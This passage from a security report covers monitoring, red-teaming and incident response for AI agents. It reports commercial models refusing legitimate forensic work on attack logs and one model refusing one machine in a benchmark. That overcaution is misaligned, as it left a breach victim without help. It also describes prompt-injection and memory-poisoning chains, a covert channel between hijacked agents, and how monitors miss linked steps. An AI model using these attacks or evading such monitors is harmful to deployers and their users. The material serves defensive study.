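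These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that each step would prevent the whole loss, but the pattern should hold for most companies. A monitor that is usually wrong can still be reliable enough to justify pausing a session but far too unreliable to justify taking a company offline, so using one alarm threshold for every response is a poor design.

Attackers can also trigger false alarms deliberately. If a phrase in an email pauses the assistant, someone could send that phrase to every employee and stop the office's work. The damage is smaller if only the session that opened the email pauses, and if the employee can resume it after checking the proposed action. But the employee's approval offers no protection when the employee is the attacker, so a provider that suspects a customer needs its own staff to review the case.

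### How many alarms people can review

Every automatic pause eventually needs an answer, and a small blue team can fall behind quickly. Suppose one analyst is on duty, each alarm takes 20 minutes to investigate, and alarms arrive at random. If ρ is the share of the analyst's time that alarms take up and s is the time for each one, the average wait before the analyst opens an alarm is

wait = ρ × s ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ))

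| Alarms per hour | Share of time taken up | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 67% | 20 minutes |
| 2.5 | 83% | 50 minutes |

With two alarms an hour, the analyst has a third of the shift free, but the average alarm waits longer than Kennedy's whole attack took. Raising the rate to two and a half alarms an hour more than doubles the wait. A team that wants fast responses therefore has to accept that its analysts will often be idle, or reduce the number of alarms that reach them.

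Sorting alarms by severity helps urgent ones get reviewed sooner, but only if the severity is right. At Hugging Face it was too low. A sensible precaution is to raise an alarm's severity when several weak signals involve the same machine or credential.

Weekends are expensive to cover because keeping one analyst on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays or illness. Many deployers can't afford that, but they can page someone at home for serious alarms, as Hugging Face now does, and have software pause the affected session until that person responds.

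Investigating an attack afterward takes far more reading. Hugging Face's investigators grouped the recorded actions into about 6,280 clusters of related activity. An analyst spending one minute on each cluster would need about 13 eight-hour days to read them all. Many of the payloads were also encrypted.

### Language models as investigators

Hugging Face's investigators used their own language model agents to analyze the full record of the attack to rebuild the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours, and the company says this work would usually take days.

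Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, including Claude Opus and Fable. They refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands and the models' safeguards did not distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran a compressed version on its own infrastructure, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

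This is a drawback of the safeguards, and it affected a victim during an emergency. A provider could arrange access for verified incident responders in advance, but the provider would still receive logs full of working passwords. Hugging Face recommends having a capable private model tested and ready before an incident. A deployer that does so should also protect the model, since an intruder who takes it over could read the investigation.

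Decoding the intruders' data produced the most measurable gain. They had compressed and encrypted much of it in pieces, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets investigators eventually recovered. GLM-5.2 worked out the method and found the key, which the agents had leaked across their own logs. The secrets the plain search missed were mostly access tokens. A team relying on that search would have left them active and thought the cleanup was complete.

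The comparison can't show what both searches missed. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, while the company's first disclosure mentions tens of thousands. Most of the detail came from the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face retrieved while stopping the attack. The logs were on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. The investigators matched them to records from the company's own systems. This check is important because a language model can produce a convincing timeline with an event in the wrong place.

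An investigator usually won't have the attacker's logs, so a model has to work from the victim's records and look for what is missing. Freitas and Gharib (2026), at Microsoft, describe an agent that does this continuously for incidents in Microsoft Defender, the company's security product. It puts alerts, other events, behaviour data and information about known threats on one timeline and looks for missing steps in the attack. For example, if the timeline shows data leaving a machine but not how the intruder got in, the agent can search for the entry. When it finds a hidden part of an attack, it creates a new alert with an explanation.

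This extends the older practice of reasoning backwards from a late stage of an attack to the earlier ones. It could have suited Hugging Face, where the evidence was spread across many weak signals. But a gap in a timeline may have an innocent explanation, such as a log that nobody kept. If the agent fills the gap with a guess, an analyst may waste hours on an event that never happened. Each new alert should therefore link to the original log entries, so that a person can check it without repeating the whole investigation.

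A model that investigates an intrusion can also be attacked through the logs it reads. The logs contain text that the intruder wrote, which may include a prompt injection, such as an instruction to ignore one address or to report that the incident is over. The investigating model should therefore read copies of the logs and have no permission to change the originals, close an alert or use any credential it finds.

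## Testing whether the defence would notice an attack

Hugging Face seems to have learned from a real intrusion that its alert would not page anyone at the weekend. A company can find a fault like that without suffering a real intrusion by running a harmless attack on its own system and timing the response.

### Automated scanners

An automated scanner sends a library of test inputs to an AI system, scores each response and reports the failures. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) compares several free ones. Garak has more than 20 attacks with matching checks and mostly searches the response for particular strings. Microsoft's PyRIT uses a language model to judge the response. It can also turn one test input into many variants, including translations.

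*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that quickly scans AI systems for weaknesses. A person states the goals in ordinary language, and the agent assembles the attacks and scoring itself. In about three hours, it ran 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout model, and about 85 percent of its attacks succeeded.

That percentage is the attack success rate, the main figure a scan usually reports. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that it can change from one session to the next, and that it is misleading if the test inputs are unrelated to the application's purpose. A bank's chatbot needs test inputs about banking. The bigger problem for a blue team is that the rate measures how often the model failed, not whether anyone noticed. A deployer can check which tests raised an alarm, but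 thousands of crude attacks in three hours are much easier to notice than one patient attacker.

A typical scan would also miss the courier attack, in which an assistant saved a false address on Monday and sent customs forms to it on Thursday.

| What the attack needs | In the courier example | What a typical scan does |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier setup | The false address is already in memory | Starts each test with an empty memory |
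| A delay | Three days pass | Scores the reply immediately |
| A second user | One employee looks up the courier, another sends the forms | Uses one test account |
| Connected systems | Web page, memory file and email | Sends text to one application |
| A goal specific to the organisation | Customs forms reach the wrong company | Looks for output that would be bad anywhere |

Newer automated attackers overcome some of these limits. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes one that forms a hypothesis about why an agent might fail and then tests it. In one example, six routine edits to a configuration file together remove a security check from a software team's release process. But every attempt ran in a fresh copy of the environment, so nothing planted in one attempt could take effect in a later one.

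Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model at OpenAI that could change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files in each test. They also tested it against a real vending machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. The attacking model cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. People had chosen these goals and given the model a simulation to practise on, so an automated attacker can evidently pursue a goal specific to one organisation once a person has thought of it.

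### Scanners compared with human testers

Studies disagree about whether human or automated attacks work better. Nasr and colleagues compared them on 29 prompt injection scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search with up to 800 queries per scenario succeeded in 69 percent. However, the human result combines many people's attempts, and the best single person succeeded in 75 percent.

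Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found the opposite in 30 public hacking challenges. Automated approaches solved 69.5 percent of the challenges they were tried on, and manual approaches solved 47.6 percent. The participants chose their own methods, so those who wrote programs may have been more skilled or more determined. The study also labelled every session of ten or fewer requests as manual, so people who gave up after a few tries probably lowered the manual figure. On some challenges that needed creative reasoning, manual solvers were about five times faster when they succeeded.

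In Wallace and colleagues' tests, GPT-Red found more working injections than human testers had. The researchers add that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red did not consider.

All three comparisons tested prompts against a single application or agent. None covered an attack chain that lasts for days or crosses several users and systems, so there is little evidence that people are better than scanners at finding such chains. The main reason to use human testers is that they can set up tests that scanners don't, and better scanners could weaken that reason.

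### A joint exercise

A joint exercise by the red team and the blue team, often called a purple team exercise, tests the alarms and the people as well as the model. The teams choose one attack chain that would hurt the organisation, and the red team carries it out with harmless markers in place of real data. Both teams then work out which stages left a record, which raised an alarm and when someone acted. They repair the worst gap and run the chain again.

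Suppose the office rehearses the courier attack. The red team copies the courier's page to its own server and adds an address that leads to a test mailbox. The customs forms are dummies, each containing a unique string that both teams can search for in the logs. Before starting, they agree who can call off the exercise and how they will remove the false address from the assistant's memory. These are the invented results of the first run:

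| Stage | Recorded? | Alarmed? | Stopped in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00, the assistant reads the test page | Yes, with the full text | No | No |
| Monday 10:01, it saves the false address | Partly: the entry, but not its source | No | No |
| Thursday 14:00, another employee's session loads the address | No | No | No |
| Thursday 14:02, the assistant emails the dummy forms | Yes | Yes, at 14:03, for a new outside recipient | No, an analyst opened the alarm at 14:41 |

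The office recorded most of the attack and raised an alarm, but still lost the forms. A faster analyst would not have saved them, because the alarm came a minute after the email left. The most valuable fix is therefore for the software to hold any email whose recipient address came only from outside text until the employee confirms the recipient. Logging memory reads and the source of each memory entry would help investigators afterwards, but would not have stopped this email. The office should also test the new check on a normal week's email, because employees will soon confirm everything without looking if it interrupts them too often.

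For the second run, the red team should change something, such as the page, the length of the delay or the way the data leaves. Otherwise the office may have learned to catch only the first test. Recording why the chain worked also helps. Mao and colleagues store the condition that made each attack possible, and repairing those conditions lowered attack success on one benchmark by 41 percentage points. If an old attack later fails, the team can use this record to check whether the weakness is gone or the attack just no longer fits the system.

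How much the defenders know beforehand affects the result of a test. *Hiding in the AI Traffic* (2025) describes a small exercise in which colleagues acting as the blue team knew that an AI-driven attack would come within a certain period, and tried to detect it on a test network. Afterwards they received the logs of a full attack to study. This is good training, but people who expect an attack watch more closely than usual. A later run without warning would give a fairer measure of response time.

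In many organisations, the attacking and defending teams are the same people. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of testing for generative AI, found that one person or unit often both looked for weaknesses and recommended fixes. People who do both jobs will know exactly where the logs are, which speeds up repairs, but they may avoid attacks they already know they can't detect.

### Coverage tables

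Companies often summarise their readiness by listing every technique in a catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS and marking the ones they have a detection rule for. The office could have separate rules for injected text, changes to memory and data leaving by email, and so mark every technique in the courier attack as covered. The attack could still succeed, because each step was permitted and no rule connected Monday's page with Thursday's email.

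Adding up the detection rates of separate rules also exaggerates their combined strength. Suppose an attack has four stages and a rule for each stage detects half of the attacks. If the rules miss attacks independently, at least one will fire in 94 percent of cases. If the same well-disguised attacks get past all four, at least one will fire in only 50 percent of cases, which is what an attacker is trying to achieve by making every step look like office work.

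A mark in the table may also overstate what the defence can detect. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) found that security products' ability to observe the same technique varied greatly between evaluations. Attackers can carry out the same technique using quite different procedures, and a rule may catch only one of them.

A high total can also hide uneven coverage. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue, gives detection guidance for 88.3 percent of 333 techniques relevant to healthcare. But ATT&CK lists an average of only 0.67 data sources per reconnaissance technique, compared with 5.0 per technique for taking data out. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since attackers do much of their research where the victim has no logs. Still, a hospital following the guidance would be best equipped to notice an attack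 when data is already being taken out.

Tests of AI systems that do blue-team work have a similar weakness. In *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) argue that testing tasks separately can't replace testing a whole response, because it leaves out the links between tasks. Their proposed benchmark follows the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. At each stage, for example every 30 minutes, the system has to decide whether odd events are isolated or belong to one campaign across several machines, and cite the log entries that support its answer. They have published the design but no results.

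A company could add a second table listing the attack chains it has rehearsed, the date of each rehearsal and whether anyone stopped the attack in time. This table would be much shorter than the list of techniques, and harder to fill with untested rules.

### Four attacks on AEGIS

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a monitor can no longer connect events. Their system, AEGIS, monitors AI agents on supercomputers that many researchers share. Each agent has a list of what it may do, such as which files it may open and how much data it may send, and AEGIS checks the agent's behaviour against this list every second.

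The researchers ran four attacks. Three started with malicious instructions, one in a shared data file, one in a temporary folder that several users' jobs could read, and one in the output of a compromised tool. The fourth used two hijacked agents. One left sensitive data in a shared location, and the other collected it and sent it out through the encrypted connection to its language model. In a controlled simulation, they then removed the detection mechanisms one at a time.

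| Version of AEGIS | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Complete | 4 of 4 |
| Without limits on data volume | 3 of 4 |
| Without the check for sensitive files | 3 of 4 |
| Without links between agents | 3 of 4 |
| Without patterns of known injections | 3 of 4 |
| With only a list of permitted file paths | 0 of 4 |

Removing each mechanism let through the one attack it was meant to catch. The hidden channel between the two agents appeared only in the cluster-wide graph, which combines the file and network activity of all agents. The graph raises an alarm when one agent reads from a path that another has recently written to. A comparison tool that analysed each agent separately caught none of the four attacks.

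Four attacks are enough to show that such a gap exists and that joining the records can close it, but they can't establish a detection rate. Even if the four were a random sample of real attacks, catching all of them would be consistent with a true rate as low as 47 percent, at 95 percent confidence. They were not a random sample, because the same researchers designed the attacks and the defence, which partly explains the neat pattern in the table. When the researchers ran the attacks on the working system, the coordinated one also broke a rule about forbidden paths, so AEGIS would probably have raised some alarm even without the graph.

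AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions, but that result is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 7 percent per action. The working system also ran on a single machine, so the tests don't show how well the graph would work across thousands of machines.

Detection took about half a second, and between 50 and 519 bytes had typically left by then. That is a tiny part of a research dataset, but enough for a password or an access key. In the office's exercise table, such an attack would count as recorded and as having raised an alarm, but whether AEGIS had stopped it in time would depend on what those bytes contained.

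### Threat hunting

Threat hunting is a search that starts from a hypothesis instead of an alarm. A hunter at the office might suppose an assistant has sent a document to an address no employee supplied. They would list every outside address the assistants have emailed in the past three months, remove those that appear in employees' requests or contacts, and trace where the rest came from. This could uncover the courier attack even if every detector had missed it. If the hunter can't trace an address because nobody logged the memory reads, the office has found a logging gap to fix.

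People may find multi-step attacks that tools miss because they know the organisation and can suspect activity that no rule covers. This argument was stronger when tools only applied fixed rules. Language models can now also generate hypotheses and search logs, as Hugging Face's investigation showed.

Models did badly in early tests of hunting for attacks in logs. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and no hints. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8 percent of the malicious events. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports a run with 11 models, in which no model found more than half of the malicious events for every attacker tactic. Simbian, the security company behind the benchmark, has a commercial interest in that result. It claims 95 percent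 accuracy when models work with additional tooling, according to SecurityBrief US, but that is a different measure on different data. Newer models have also replaced the five in the original test, so the 3.8 percent result is weak evidence of what the best models can do in December 2026.

Models did much better when they had alerts to start from. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks from ten compromised machines, together with the security alerts. Only 30 to 40 percent of the attackers' actions had triggered an alert. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall detection score, at 79.0 percent, although it refused to work on one of the ten machines. Models generally found what the alerts pointed to but often missed changes that had triggered no alert, and they did worse on longer and broader attacks. Even so, they averaged 58.8 percent at detecting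 the ways intruders had arranged to stay on a machine, compared with 2.1 percent for a conventional scan.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 51 scenarios in which the analyst already has an alert or another lead. Several models were good at spotting data theft, but on other tasks they often reported ordinary activity as an attack. A threat hunter using them would still have to check many of their findings.

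These benchmarks mainly compare models with one another, so they don't show that people would do better. A person who had to read 100,000 records in an afternoon might well find fewer than 3.8 percent of the malicious events, and at Perplexity an AI agent was the first to notice the attack. The general claim that people find chains that tools miss therefore lacks good evidence. It is more plausible that people can suggest hypotheses based on facts that aren't in the logs, such as that the courier has never asked for paperwork by email. A model can then run the search far faster than a person could.

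An office can test this on its own data after a joint exercise, because it knows which log entries belong to the attack. It could give the same logs and two hours to a hunter, a model, and another hunter working with a model, then count the stages each found and the false leads each followed. One attack chain would prove little, but the office could repeat the test after every new exercise.
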